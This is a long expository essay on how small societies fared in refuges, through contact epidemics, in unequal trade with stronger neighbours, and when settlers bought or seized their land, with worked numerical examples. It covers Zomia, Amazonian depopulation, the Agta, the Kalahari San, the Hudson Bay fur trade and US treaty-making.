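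Farmers don't seem to have driven Central African foragers as a whole into the forest. *Population interconnectivity over the past 120,000 years explains distribution and diversity* modelled the locations of 749 camps of 11 forager populations. Climate, especially how much rainfall varied over the year, predicted the locations well, and adding where farming populations lived did not improve the predictions.

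Some foragers even held excellent farmland until recently. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* gives California's Central Valley and parts of eastern and western Australia as examples. These areas are highly productive today, but few of the earliest domesticated plants and animals were likely to have reached them. The foragers there were safe from farmers only until suitable crops and livestock arrived.

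### Hills beyond the reach of kingdoms

Farmable land can also be a refuge if it is hard to govern. The political scientist James Scott made this case for upland Southeast Asia in *The art of not being governed* (2009). He called the region Zomia and defined it as nearly all the land above about 300 metres from Vietnam's Central Highlands to northeastern India. Scott estimated that it covers 2.5 million square kilometres and has about a hundred million people from ethnic minorities, as quoted in a review in the history journal Connections.

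In Scott's account, the lowland kingdoms wanted people to tax and put to work, and many of those people fled to the hills. *Zomia, Land Without State* (Delalande, 2013) notes that Scott describes the mountains as a refuge for two thousand years. Hill peoples scattered over rugged ground and farmed in ways that let them move. They changed their ethnic identities when it suited them, followed prophets, and passed on their histories orally, which made them easy to revise. Scott treats all of these practices as strategies for avoiding state control.

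The historian Victor Lieberman agrees with Scott that the hill peoples shaped their own societies and that the lowland kingdoms influenced them, but doubts much of the rest of his argument, in a critique summarised by Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010). Outside central Vietnam, Lieberman finds little documentary evidence that large numbers of people fled to the hills. Scott also made little use of sources in Burmese, and put literacy in Southeast Asia below 1 per cent, whereas Lieberman documents about 50 per cent for Burma in 1800. Borneo is the most difficult case for Scott's argument. Its highlanders also practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, but no predatory lowland state surrounded them. If those traits can develop where there is no state to escape, they are poor evidence that other hill peoples were escaping one.

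One commenter on the post objected that people who flee a state seldom leave records of their flight, and that oral traditions in northeastern India do describe such escapes. That is a fair reason not to treat the lack of records as proof that nobody fled. But it doesn't show how many people did, and Scott's argument depends on the number being large.

The dispute bears on whether a people under pressure can survive by moving into a refuge, or whether refuges mainly protect those who already know how to live there. Evidence from Asian foragers suggests that moving into a refuge can harm those who do it. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* cites a study of 34 groups, 27 of which shrank in effective population after farming reached their region. The decline was especially common on islands and among groups displaced to isolated highlands or plateaus unsuitable for extensive farming.

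### When the land becomes worth taking

A refuge can fail without any change in the land or its residents. A hill might hold ore that sells for $100 a tonne at the coast but costs $70 to dig and $50 to carry out by mule. Nobody will mine it at a loss of $20 a tonne. If a road cuts the carrying cost to $10, the mine makes a profit of $20 a tonne, and newcomers move onto the hill.

New farming methods can do the same. Medupe and colleagues note that many parts of Africa that recently had foragers or small-scale gardeners now have intensive farming. Machine-drilled boreholes supply water where rain is unreliable, chemicals kill tsetse flies, and electric fences keep elephants off crops. In Brazil's Xingu basin, *We are protectors, not protestors* names expanding soya plantations and the Belo Monte dam as the main causes of a recent rise in conflicts.

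Scheidel, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2023) studied such pressures worldwide, using 3,081 conflicts over development projects from an online atlas of environmental disputes. Indigenous peoples were affected in at least 34 per cent of them. Mining, fossil fuels, dams, and a combined sector of farming, forestry, fishing and livestock caused more than three-quarters of the conflicts. Loss of landscape was reported in 56 per cent of the cases that affected Indigenous peoples, loss of livelihood in 52 per cent and loss of land in 50 per cent. All three losses were significantly more common in the farming and forestry sector, so a new plantation may threaten residents at least as much as a new mine. Mongabay's *Over a third of conflicts over development projects affect Indigenous people* (2023) counts 740 affected groups, with the Quechua of South America appearing most often.

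The 34 per cent is a share of the conflicts recorded in the atlas, not the chance that a group will lose its land or the share of projects that harm Indigenous peoples. As *Environmental conflicts and defenders* explains, the atlas records a case when people mobilise against a particular project. It therefore leaves out projects that residents welcomed and projects that displaced people who were unable to protest. It also has thin coverage of Russia, Central Asia and the Pacific. The atlas does not establish that each place had once been a refuge, but it does show that outsiders now want the minerals, rivers or soil in many places where Indigenous peoples still live.

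Maps suggest that this pressure is widespread. Kennedy, Fariss and colleagues estimate in *Indigenous Peoples’ lands are threatened by industrial development* (2023) that nearly 60 per cent of Indigenous lands, or 22.7 million square kilometres, are under threat. Weak recognition and protection of territorial rights add to the risk in the countries where the threat is highest. World Resources Institute's *Undermining Rights* finds that legal mining concessions and illegal mines together cover more than 20 per cent of Indigenous lands in the Amazon.

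Demand for the metals in electric cars, solar panels and wind turbines is now raising the value of more such land. Mongabay reports that over half of the projects to mine these metals are on or near Indigenous lands. One of the most disputed is Las Bambas, a copper mine in Peru that began commercial production in 2016. Nearby communities have complained of irregular land sales, polluted water and broken agreements, and their blockades have repeatedly stopped production. In 2022, several of these communities proposed becoming partners in the mine.

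## Contact, epidemics and recovery

People who live beyond the reach of an expanding economy usually escape its diseases, so few of them have immunity when outsiders arrive. Contact with Europeans reduced many societies in the Americas to a small fraction of their former size. Population counts from twentieth-century Brazil show that groups that survived the first years of contact often grew very fast afterwards.

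### Why contact killed so many

In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales. In cities of more than about 250,000 people, the disease never went away. In towns of 10,000 to 250,000, it came in regular waves and died out in between. In smaller places it appeared only when an infected person brought it in, spread to nearly everyone and vanished. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, use this pattern to explain why small, isolated societies suffered so badly. Outbreaks could be so far apart that the survivors of the last one had died of old age, leaving people of every age able to catch the disease at once.

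When a whole village is ill, hardly anyone can nurse the sick, tend crops or fetch food. A missed planting meant hunger, which made the next outbreak deadlier. The historian David Jones, in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), adds that many of these infections kill adults more readily than children, and that measles weakens the body's defences against other diseases. Europeans were vulnerable in the same way wherever a disease had been absent for long enough. When smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707, it killed 20 to 36 per cent of the population, depending on the estimate.

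Kim Hill, one of the anthropologists behind the Amazonian study, was present soon after several first contacts and saw how much care mattered. After a band of Northern Ache in Paraguay was contacted in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics against pneumonia, and only one of 25 people died. A missionary family stayed with another Ache group of 35, and none of the group died. Missionaries among the Yora of Peru provided good care for up to six months, but then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. These are only a handful of cases, but the Yora deaths are hard to blame on anything inborn.

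Many historians have nevertheless written that Native Americans had "no immunity". Jones objects that this could mean three things. People might have lacked protective genes, they might not have been exposed to the disease as children, or hunger and exhaustion under colonial rule might have weakened them. The geneticist James Neel studied a first measles outbreak among the Yanomami in 1968 and found no inborn susceptibility. Later researchers found normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines. The evidence for a genetic weakness is somewhat stronger for tuberculosis. Some researchers also suspect that Native Americans' genetic similarity helped viruses spread, since a virus adapted to one person would be well adapted to the next. Jones thinks we probably can't know how much genes contributed, because Europeans and Native Americans had been mixing for five centuries before scientists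 could study the question properly.

War and forced labour added to the deaths and help to explain why some peoples lost far more than others. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi‐Bacci, 2006) reports that the Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518. In Peru, civil wars were the main cause of decline during the first two decades of Spanish rule, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Disease may still have contributed to the Taíno's early decline, because another disease had broken out on Hispaniola in 1497. Losses also varied within Peru, which suggests that local conditions mattered. The highland region of Huamanga lost only 20 per cent of its people between 1532 and 1570, which Jones attributes to high birth rates, remoteness, shrewd politics and luck.

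Fleeing could save people from slavers and soldiers, but it could also make their lives harder. In the upper Amazon, many communities left the rivers for the rainforest, where living conditions were worse (Livi-Bacci 2016, *The Depopulation of Upper Amazonia in Colonial Times*).

### The toll across the Americas

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population of the Americas fell by 90 per cent, from about 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. For the 1492 figure, the researchers collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, added up every possible combination and took the median total. Half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million, which gives a loss of 87 to 92 per cent.

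The true uncertainty is much wider. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of the later population or the death rate, so they fixed the population in 1600 at 6 million, the median of earlier studies, and varied only the starting population. They also gave every estimate equal weight, regardless of its quality.

Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492, and estimates for Hispaniola alone range from 60,000 to 8 million. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated 8.4 million for the whole hemisphere. Henry Dobyns later argued for 112 million, because he thought epidemics had killed most people before Europeans met and recorded them. If 6 million were left in 1600, the population had fallen by 29 per cent on Kroeber's estimate and 95 per cent on Dobyns's. Kroeber's estimate is almost certainly too low, since it largely leaves out those early deaths.

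A population could lose 90 per cent of its people even if no single epidemic killed most of them. Koch and colleagues note that a new disease often killed about 30 per cent of a population, and that at least eight major diseases arrived. Eight such epidemics with no recovery in between would leave only 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent, of the population. Jones points out that a population shrinking by just 2 to 3 per cent a year would also lose 90 to 95 per cent of its members in a century. Overwork, hunger and the loss of spouses could all have kept births below deaths for that long.

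### Crash and rebound in Brazil

Researchers can follow some groups in Brazil through contact using actual population counts. Hamilton and colleagues studied 238 societies, the survivors of roughly four times as many. They date contact from the first sustained peaceful dealings with missionaries, officials or other Brazilians, and a great deal of harm had usually happened by then. For 22 groups they found an earlier population estimate, made on average 45 years before contact, when the groups were 5.5 times larger than at contact.

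Another 24 groups were counted at contact and at least once more within the next twenty years. Their median size at contact was 189 people, and they shrank by a further 43 per cent on average. The lowest count came 8.6 years after contact on average, although some groups began to recover within the first few years. In the model that best fitted these groups, growth then levelled off at about 2.8 per cent a year. The median growth rate from counts made more than ten years after contact was 4 per cent, and Hamilton and colleagues put the usual rate at 3 to 4 per cent, among the fastest recorded in any human population.

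Suppose a group of 189 people falls by 43 per cent, to 108. At 2.8 per cent a year, it regains its size at contact after

ln(189/108) / ln(1.028) ≈ 20 years.

But if the group had once been 5.5 times larger, with 1,040 members, it would need about 82 years to regain that number. It would have lost 90 per cent of its people between its peak and its low point, the same share that Koch and colleagues estimate for the Americas as a whole.

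Hamilton and colleagues attribute the rapid growth to the ages of the survivors. If epidemics kill mostly infants and old people, most survivors are adults who can have children. That is plausible, but few accounts of these epidemics give the ages of the dead, and some report deaths mainly among children while others report them mainly among the elderly. Births also account for only part of the growth, because a larger band grows in the census when a shrinking one joins it.

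Hamilton and colleagues used the year of contact, the distance to the nearest town and the distance to the nearest major road as rough signs of access to medicine. None of the three had a detectable effect on how fast groups grew after the crash. The researchers warn that this does not show that health care was useless, and with so few groups a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The year did affect how many people died. Walker and colleagues compiled records of 117 epidemics that together killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles caused 37 per cent of the recorded outbreaks, influenza 25 per cent and malaria 13 per cent. In a typical case, 32 of 180 people (18 per cent) died within a year. The average death rate was higher, at 25 per cent, because some epidemics killed as many as 97 per cent of people.

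Their model estimates a death rate of 24 per cent for an epidemic at contact in 1963 and 10 per cent for one in 2015. Within each society, epidemics also became rarer and less deadly over time. Every epidemic since 2000 killed fewer than 5 per cent, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis, which is seldom fatal. This trend does not contradict the finding about growth, because vaccines and antibiotics may well have made the population crash smaller without changing how quickly survivors multiplied afterwards.

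### Why the starting number mattered most

Hamilton and colleagues then simulated groups of 2 to 1,024 people over the century after contact. Each person's yearly chance of dying depended on age, and women had 5.8 children on average. For the first twenty years, the researchers raised the death rates enough to reproduce the crash they had seen in the censuses. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted a group as extinct if only one person was left.

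A group's size at contact predicted its survival better than anything else. Groups of two died out in 98 per cent of the runs, while groups of more than 500 almost never did. Changes in birth and death rates made the most difference to groups of about 15. Smaller groups survived or died out mainly by luck, and much larger ones could withstand a worse epidemic.

A small band is more likely than a large one to lose all its women in an epidemic. If each woman has a 43 per cent chance of dying, a band with two women has an 18 per cent chance of losing both, while a band with ten has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of losing them all.

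That calculation treats each death as independent, but people who share food, houses and infections tend to die together. Hamilton and Walker (2026), in *Demographic synchrony increases volatility and extinction risk in human populations*, measured this effect using 1,580 counts of 227 Brazilian populations. If people's fates were independent, quadrupling a population would halve the fluctuations in its growth rate. In the data, halving them took about sixteen times as many people. A village of 400 therefore fluctuated as if it were made up of about 20 independent units. Hamilton and Walker infer that a population that seems safe at 100 people may need 10,000.

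The village counts are too patchy to support that conclusion firmly. If census-takers made similar percentage errors in small and large villages, those errors would produce some of the same pattern. The populations also grew by 3.2 per cent a year on average, even though the median count was only 414 people. Still, shared disasters are a good reason to think a few hundred people in one place are less safe than the simulation implies. The simulation also left out inbreeding, which would add to the danger for the smallest groups.

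Links between villages can help a group recover, because neighbours supply spouses and take in survivors. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to track the gardens of eight groups still living in isolation. Seven probably had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth. The exception was a group of Pano speakers in the Brazilian state of Acre. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, reported that this group numbered 500 to 1,000 and lived in at least four clusters of longhouses. The area they cleared had grown by 17 per cent a year since 2015. No human population grows that fast through births, so steel tools may explain part of the increase.

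### What the survivors' numbers leave out

Hamilton and colleagues put the minimum viable population at around 100, because the median low point among 128 surviving groups was 108. But half of those groups fell below 108 and survived, a few of them after falling to single digits. The data cover only surviving groups, so they cannot show how many others died out after falling to 108, or to 300. The 43 per cent fall and the rapid rebound also describe only groups that lasted. Mergers add to this survivorship bias, since a band that merges into its neighbours can disappear from the records while making the neighbours' growth look stronger.

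Even where numbers recovered, births could not bring back land that others had occupied in the meantime. The group in the example above would spend 82 years with fewer people than before to use or defend its territory. The amount of land outsiders took in such periods varied enormously, as Tasmania and Māori New Zealand show. Languages are vulnerable for other reasons. The elders who know the most may die first, survivors who join another group may raise their children in that group's language, and later generations need the national language for school and work.

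Brazil's Indigenous population has grown faster than the number of people who speak an Indigenous language. Peters and Loschi (2025), in *2022 Census*, report for the national statistics office that the Indigenous population rose from 896,917 in 2010 to 1,694,836 in 2022. Births alone cannot explain this growth of 5.4 per cent a year, and the office points to better counting and to people who now feel able to declare themselves Indigenous. The number of people aged five and over who spoke an Indigenous language rose from 293,853 to 433,980, but their share of the Indigenous population fell from 37 to 29 per cent.

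Inside officially recognised Indigenous Lands, the share of people speaking an Indigenous language rose from 57 to 63 per cent. The national share fell, probably in part because many city residents who had grown up with Portuguese newly declared themselves Indigenous. Remoteness may also protect languages on Indigenous Lands, but still living among other speakers surely helps.

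## Trade and dependence between unequal neighbours

Contact brought epidemics, but it also brought iron tools, cloth, grain and tobacco. Many small societies traded with larger neighbours for centuries. Economists have long argued that trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at producing everything. The argument is sound, but it depends on conditions that often did not hold at frontiers.

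### How the weaker side can gain

Suppose a forager can get 4 kg of meat or 2 kg of grain from a day's work, and a farmer can get 5 kg of meat or 10 kg of grain. The farmer is better at both, but the forager gives up only half a kilo of grain for each kilo of meat, while the farmer gives up 2 kg. The forager therefore has a comparative advantage in meat, which means giving up less of other goods to produce it.

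If the forager and the farmer trade meat and grain kilo for kilo, a day's hunting gets the forager 4 kg of grain, compared with the 2 kg he could grow in that time. A day's farming gets the farmer 10 kg of meat, compared with the 5 kg he could hunt. Both benefit at any rate between 0.5 and 2 kg of grain per kilo of meat, so how they share the gain depends on bargaining. At 0.55 kg, a day's hunting would get the forager only 2.2 kg of grain.

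Now suppose that farmers clear much of the forest, and a day's hunting yields the forager only 1 kg of meat. If meat still trades one for one with grain, this buys 1 kg of grain, half of what the forager could grow, so the gain from trade has disappeared. Scarcity might raise the price of meat, but not by much if the farmers can keep pigs.

The theorem also assumes that both sides keep their resources and are free to refuse a deal. If the forest stayed intact but the farmers took the land where the forager could have grown grain, a forager who needed grain might accept a quarter of a kilo for each kilo of meat. A day's hunting would then bring in 1 kg of grain, half of what the forager could once have grown. Each exchange would still leave both sides better off than no exchange, but the forager would be worse off than if the farmers had never arrived. The theorem also assumes that the stronger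 side's time is limited, which would no longer be true if that side could cheaply copy itself.

### Meat for rice

Foragers in many parts of the world have traded wild meat to farmers for starchy food, and have often also supplied forest goods and farm labour. In *Contemporary Relations between Agta and Their Farming Neighbours*, Minter (2009) notes, for example, that the Efe work the land of their Lese neighbours in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and that the Baka and Bagyeli work for Bantu-speaking farmers in Cameroon.

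Anthropologists disagree about how much the forest foragers of central Africa needed farmers. Colin Turnbull, who studied the Mbuti, argued that they could live without farmers because they sometimes lived on wild food alone. Headland and Reid (1989), in *Hunter-gatherers and Their Neighbors from Prehistory to the Present*, replied that nobody had found forest foragers living independently of farmers anywhere in Africa, and that the forest probably held too little wild food to support them for long. Later modelling casts some doubt on that reply, because the location of farming populations did not help to predict where these foragers camp. Even foragers who ate farmers' food were not necessarily under farmers' control. Solway and Lee (1990) note that the Mbuti in Turnbull's account seem entirely subservient in the villages but quite autonomous in the forest.

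Thomas Headland knew the trade between foragers and farmers best from the Agta of Casiguran, in northeastern Luzon, where he began fieldwork in 1962. The Agta ate mainly rice, and wild starches appeared in only 2 per cent of meals. They grew less than 5 per cent of the rice in their own fields and got almost all the rest from farmers in return for wild meat, forest products or labour.

Headland and Reid think this exchange is very old. People were growing rice nearby by about 1400 BC, and the Agta speak languages descended from those of the incoming farmers, which suggests that the Agta's ancestors once lived in close contact with those farmers. By the eighteenth century, Spanish reports described Agta as clients of Christian farmers. A client is the weaker partner in a lasting relationship, who gives a patron goods, work and loyalty in return for support.

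*Philippine Agta Forager-Serfs* (Griffin 1991) describes these partnerships, called *ibay*, which could continue from one generation to the next. An Agta man or woman usually had two or three farming partners. Two legs of a wild pig and a strip of fat brought very roughly four kilos of unhusked rice, but the amount varied with past favours and debts. A good partner gave food on credit after a typhoon, an illness or a run of bad hunting, and the Agta repaid it in meat or work.

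The Agta had reason to want such debts, because a farmer waiting for meat would keep feeding the hunter. But debt also let the farmer take a larger share of the next pig. The farmers generally had more bargaining power because they needed the trade less. They ate meat only now and then, whereas most Agta adults were addicted to tobacco and refused to go foraging without enough of it. Tobacco grew poorly on the Pacific coast, and the farmers didn't share their seeds or their knowledge of how to grow it. Griffin suspects that the farmers' control over tobacco, rather than the older exchange of meat for rice, first made the Agta dependent.

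Farmers also stopped the Agta from growing their own food. Some forbade them to clear fields, while others let them clear the land and then took it by theft, force or paying too little. Headland (1986), in *Why foragers do not become farmers*, explained this with the ecological principle that two groups competing for the same resources in one place cannot both keep living off them. On this view, the farmers kept land from the Agta because Agta farmers would have been rivals.

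Minter's later fieldwork in three Agta settlements suggests that this outcome was common but not inevitable. At remote Divisoria, the Agta sold some land to newcomers but still had more in the early 2000s than in the late 1940s. At Diangu, a village captain took over one family's land while they were living elsewhere, and some neighbours called it fair payment for debts. The Diangu Agta still kept most of their fields and converted many to irrigated rice. However, a harvest lasted a household only about a month. Along the Disabungan River, loggers and settlers had pushed the Agta upstream onto poor soil, and their rice in 2004 could feed them for barely three weeks.

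Minter thinks the number of newcomers made much of the difference. The early pioneers were few, and they needed meat, help and company and taught the Agta to farm. Later migrants came in large groups, had no personal ties with the Agta, and regarded land left empty for a season as neglected.

Hunting ended around Casiguran. In Cultural Survival's *Basketballs for Bows and Arrows*, Headland reports that 80 per cent of the surrounding forest was old growth in 1962, and that only 3 per cent of that old growth remained at the end of the century. The deer died out, and the Agta moved from trading meat to working for wages. They earned about $2.50 a day, which bought almost three times as much as their pay in rice had in the 1960s, and older Agta said they preferred the new life. But they had lost their old livelihood and the land they could have fallen back on. They were now labourers, outnumbered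 80 to one, and at least half of the adults were chronic alcoholics.

### The Kalahari debate

The San are peoples of southern Africa whom Europeans called Bushmen. Richard Lee began studying the !Kung San of Dobe, on the border between Botswana and Namibia, in 1963. He described people who lived mainly by hunting and gathering, shared their food and owned land in common. If he is right, a small society can trade with stronger ones for centuries and still keep its own way of life. Edwin Wilmsen argued that the San foraged because others had taken everything else from them. On his account, trade helped to turn them into an underclass, and anthropologists mistook their poverty for an ancient tradition.

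*Foragers for life* (Wilmsen, 1986) cites archaeological evidence that herders entered the Kalahari roughly two thousand years ago and that trade goods from the east coast had reached its western part by AD 800. In the nineteenth century, San hunters supplied ivory, ostrich feathers and skins to African and European traders, and some San owned livestock. Wilmsen estimates that they killed about 300 elephants a year in the northwest and four times as many in the east. Tswana chiefs kept the guns and horses from this trade and used them to subdue the San and take their herds.

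In the 1880s the elephants ran out and ostrich feathers went out of fashion in Europe. Cattle became the main source of wealth, and Wilmsen points out that it takes fewer people to herd a hundred cattle than to kill one elephant. Most San therefore lost their value as workers soon after losing their animals. Some found jobs at cattle posts, and others went back to living on wild food.

Solway and Lee accept that this happened in parts of the Kalahari but deny that it happened at Dobe. A waterless belt 70 to 200 kilometres wide surrounds Dobe, and archaeologists have found no early herding settlement in the area. At one site, the lower layers held 4 pieces of pottery, the upper layers 32 and the surface 348, which looks like occasional trade that increased late. Wilmsen's evidence for San commerce includes at least 50 tons of copper ore that San produced at Tsumeb. Solway and Lee, answering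 another scholar who had used the same example, note that Tsumeb is 400 kilometres from Dobe and that its miners were a different San people.

From the 1880s, some San families at Dobe looked after cattle for Tswana owners. They drank the milk, ate animals that died and could give up the work when they liked, because their relatives still foraged and they could live off the bush too. Solway and Lee call a society economically autonomous if it can sustain itself without outside help. By that standard, they argue, the Dobe camps were still autonomous in 1964, when drought ruined the crops and milk supply of their Herero neighbours. The San managed without evident difficulty, and Herero women gathered wild food alongside them.

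Further south, in Western Kweneng, the San lost their independence earlier. They had long hunted with the Kgalagadi, Bantu-speaking neighbours who were not much richer than them. By the 1940s, the Kgalagadi were investing their earnings from trade and migrant work in cattle, ploughs and wells. A well belonged to the group that dug it, and the San had to accept unequal terms to get drinking water. One woman said they were happy to leave the village in the wet season, but "We only come back because of thirst." Cattle and ploughing also damaged the land where the San foraged.

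Solway and Lee have the better case for Dobe before the twentieth century, because we can infer little about one isolated corner of a region as large as the Kalahari from trade elsewhere in it. The drought is weaker evidence than they suggest, because surviving a bad season on wild food does not show that people could permanently do without iron or tobacco. Wilmsen is also right that by the 1960s Dobe was far from a community made up only of hunters. Nearly half of the people there were Tswana or Herero, and they owned 99 per cent of the cattle. Solway and Lee count about 2,000 cattle in 1963, while Wilmsen cites veterinary records of about 10,000 for roughly the same valleys.

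Wilmsen also disagrees with Solway and Lee about when and why the San became dependent. He traces it to the nineteenth century, when the San lost their herds and then the trade in ivory and feathers collapsed. Solway and Lee think the people of Dobe became dependent only in the 1970s and 1980s, after grazing had destroyed many of the wild plants and the government had begun handing out food. They put much of the blame on the damage to the land, because foraging had let the San refuse bad terms.

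### Beaver pelts at Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670, bought furs from Native hunters and traders at posts around the bay. It priced everything in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver pelt. A gallon of brandy cost 4 made beaver and a blanket cost 7. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the Company's accounts to work out what Native people gained from the trade.

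At York Factory, the largest post, guns, knives and other equipment made up 44 per cent of the goods that Native traders received in 1740. Kettles, blankets and other household goods made up 9 per cent, tobacco and alcohol 24 per cent, and other luxuries, mostly cloth, 23 per cent. The alcohol came to no more than ten small drinks a year for each Native adult in the region.

Demand for felt hats raised the average price of a beaver pelt in London from 5 shillings in 1713 to 16 in 1763. Hunters received part of the increase, especially where the Hudson's Bay Company had a rival. At Fort Albany, an index of the goods they got for their furs stayed close to 70 until 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when European prices were rising and the French trader La Vérendrye had entered the region. Native traders used the competition between the English and French to get better terms.

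Carlos and Lewis found that Native hunters brought in more furs when prices rose, and spent a growing share of their earnings on luxuries. Many historians had believed that the hunters wanted only a fixed quantity of goods and so worked less when prices rose. The finding is good evidence that the trade raised their living standards, since people who could live without luxuries chose to work harder for them. The Company limited the gain by paying in credit, which tied hunters to the post where they sold their furs. According to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, it paid no cash until the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer.

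Higher prices also led hunters to take too many beaver. Carlos and Lewis modelled the yearly change in a beaver population *X* with the same growth term as in the equations for foragers and farmers, minus *H*, the number that hunters take:

Δ*X* = *aX*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *H*

A beaver population adds the most animals each year when it is half of *K*, the most the region can support, so that is the size at which hunters can take the most every year without reducing it. Suppose *K* is 100,000 and the growth rate *a* is 30 per cent. Hunters can then take 7,500 a year indefinitely from a population of 50,000, but only 5,625 from one of 25,000.

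In the simulations, beaver stocks stayed near the best level until the 1730s and then fell to about half of it, which in the example would be a fall from 50,000 to 25,000. Nobody counted beaver at the time, but the trade records fit the simulated decline. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver skins a year between 1700 and 1720, and only 3,600 in 1770. The decline in skins may overstate the decline in beaver, because rival traders also bought skins.

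Competition between traders improved the hunters' terms, but it also seems to have sped up the depletion of beaver. *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) compares the areas around Fort Albany and York Factory, where French competition had raised prices, with the area around Churchill, which had no French competitors. Beaver declined around all three posts, but hunters took too many only around the two with French competition.

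Native customs made it hard to conserve beaver. A group could stop outsiders from trapping its beaver for trade but had to let them kill beaver for food. This rule protected travellers and unlucky hunters from starvation, but it also gave families less reason to save beaver for later years, because others might eat them first.

### How trades ended

On the Great Plains, hunters brought the bison close to extinction in just over a decade in the late nineteenth century. The nations that relied on the herds had been prosperous, and some, like the Comanche, had been powerful enough to dominate colonial neighbours. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, estimated the effect of the loss by comparing these nations with Native nations that had not relied on bison. To estimate the effect on height, they also compared people born before and after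 the slaughter. Colonisation harmed both groups, so a change that appears only in the bison nations probably reflects the loss of the herds. It could also reflect war and confinement to reservations, if these hit the Plains nations harder in the same years.

Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) reported in an earlier version of the study that bison-reliant people had once been the tallest in the world and that the generations born after the slaughter were among the shortest. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in bison nations than in nations that had never relied on the animals. Income per person has been 28 per cent lower on average from the second half of the twentieth century to the present.

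Feir and colleagues found that limited access to credit kept the bison nations from adjusting. The income gap is not explained by differences in farmland or self-government, or by the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided reservations into private plots. A family that cannot borrow will struggle to buy livestock or tools for a new livelihood, or to move to where the work is. Foragers who lose one resource may therefore need capital, which reservation families could seldom get, as well as new skills.

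Trade can also end if buyers find a substitute, even while the resource is still there. In the nineteenth century, hatters replaced beaver with silk in fashionable men's hats. The Agta of Luzon got a low price for their wild pork partly because farmers could eat home-raised or canned meat instead.

Sometimes buyers still wanted the goods but bypassed the people who had supplied them. The Hudson's Bay Company waited on the coast for Native middlemen to bring furs from the interior, while the French went inland and bought directly from the trappers. This gave the trappers another buyer but threatened the middlemen's business. On the Plains, commercial hunters shot bison for their hides, so the hide trade could grow without Native hunters.

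Trade protected a group best when newcomers needed the group to get what they wanted, but the group could live without selling to them. Both were true around Hudson Bay for much of the eighteenth century. The Hudson's Bay Company depended on Native people to trap, carry and trade the furs, and to supply its posts with fish and fowl. Carlos and Lewis estimate that Native people spent at least 75 to 80 per cent of their working time on hunting, gathering and other activities outside the trade, so they could usually turn down a poor offer.

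Good prices were much less reliable protection. Another article from Cultural Survival reports that the Agta often found loggers generous partners, who bought all the meat, fish and root crops they could get. The loggers were also cutting down the forest where the Agta hunted.

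## When land was seized and when it was left

Unlike fur traders, who needed Native hunters, a family that wanted to plant corn in Ohio needed only the land. Still, for about fifty years after 1790, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles against them. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) explains both the early preference for buying land and the later turn to war by comparing the costs of fighting and bargaining.

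### When buying is cheaper than fighting

Suppose some land is worth 100 to a group of settlers. If they fight for it, they have a 0.8 probability of winning, and they lose the equivalent of 30 in lives and money whether or not they win. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 to them. Buying the land at a price *P* leaves them with 100 − *P*, so they would rather buy at any price below 50.

The nation that lives there can make the same calculation. If the land is also worth 100 to its people, and war would cost them 10, fighting is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so they would accept any price above 10. A sale at any price between 10 and 50 leaves both sides better off than a war, because it saves the 40 they would together have spent on fighting.

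Now suppose the public pays for an army, which cuts the settlers' own cost of fighting from 30 to 5. Fighting is then worth 75 to them, so they would pay only 25 for the land. The war costs as much as before, but taxpayers bear most of it.

Cheaper fighting lowers the price but doesn't necessarily cause a war, since both sides could still agree on a price between 10 and 25. But a smaller mistake can now prevent a deal. If the nation's leaders think they have an even chance of winning, they will refuse anything below 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Settlers would meet that price if they had to pay for their own war, but would fight if they had a public army.

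War is also more likely when bargaining is difficult. In The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, Shawn Regan explains that the eastern nations mostly farmed and held land that their neighbours recognised as theirs. The Plains nations followed the bison, and their claims were harder to define and enforce. Regan adds that a standing army creates officers whose careers and budgets depend on fighting. Anderson later emphasised this last point most, according to a review published by the Independent Institute.

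Counts of treaties and battles broadly fit the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles then outnumbered treaties for three decades, and after the Civil War they rose sharply while treaties ceased. International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Regan dates it to the years after the Civil War. Tierney's date fits the counts better, because battles already outnumbered treaties in the 1840s.

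American leaders did reason about the cost of war in this way. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that it could buy Native land "at less expense" than it could conquer it, as Kades reports in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). Washington had reason to be cautious, since King Philip's War in the 1670s had destroyed or damaged more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. Thomas Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to David Campbell* (1792), worried that seizures of Native land would bring another expensive war. Settlers, meanwhile, wanted others to pay for their wars. Ablavsky (2014) finds that, half a century before the Mexican War, Georgia ratified the Constitution to get federal help in its war with the Creek.

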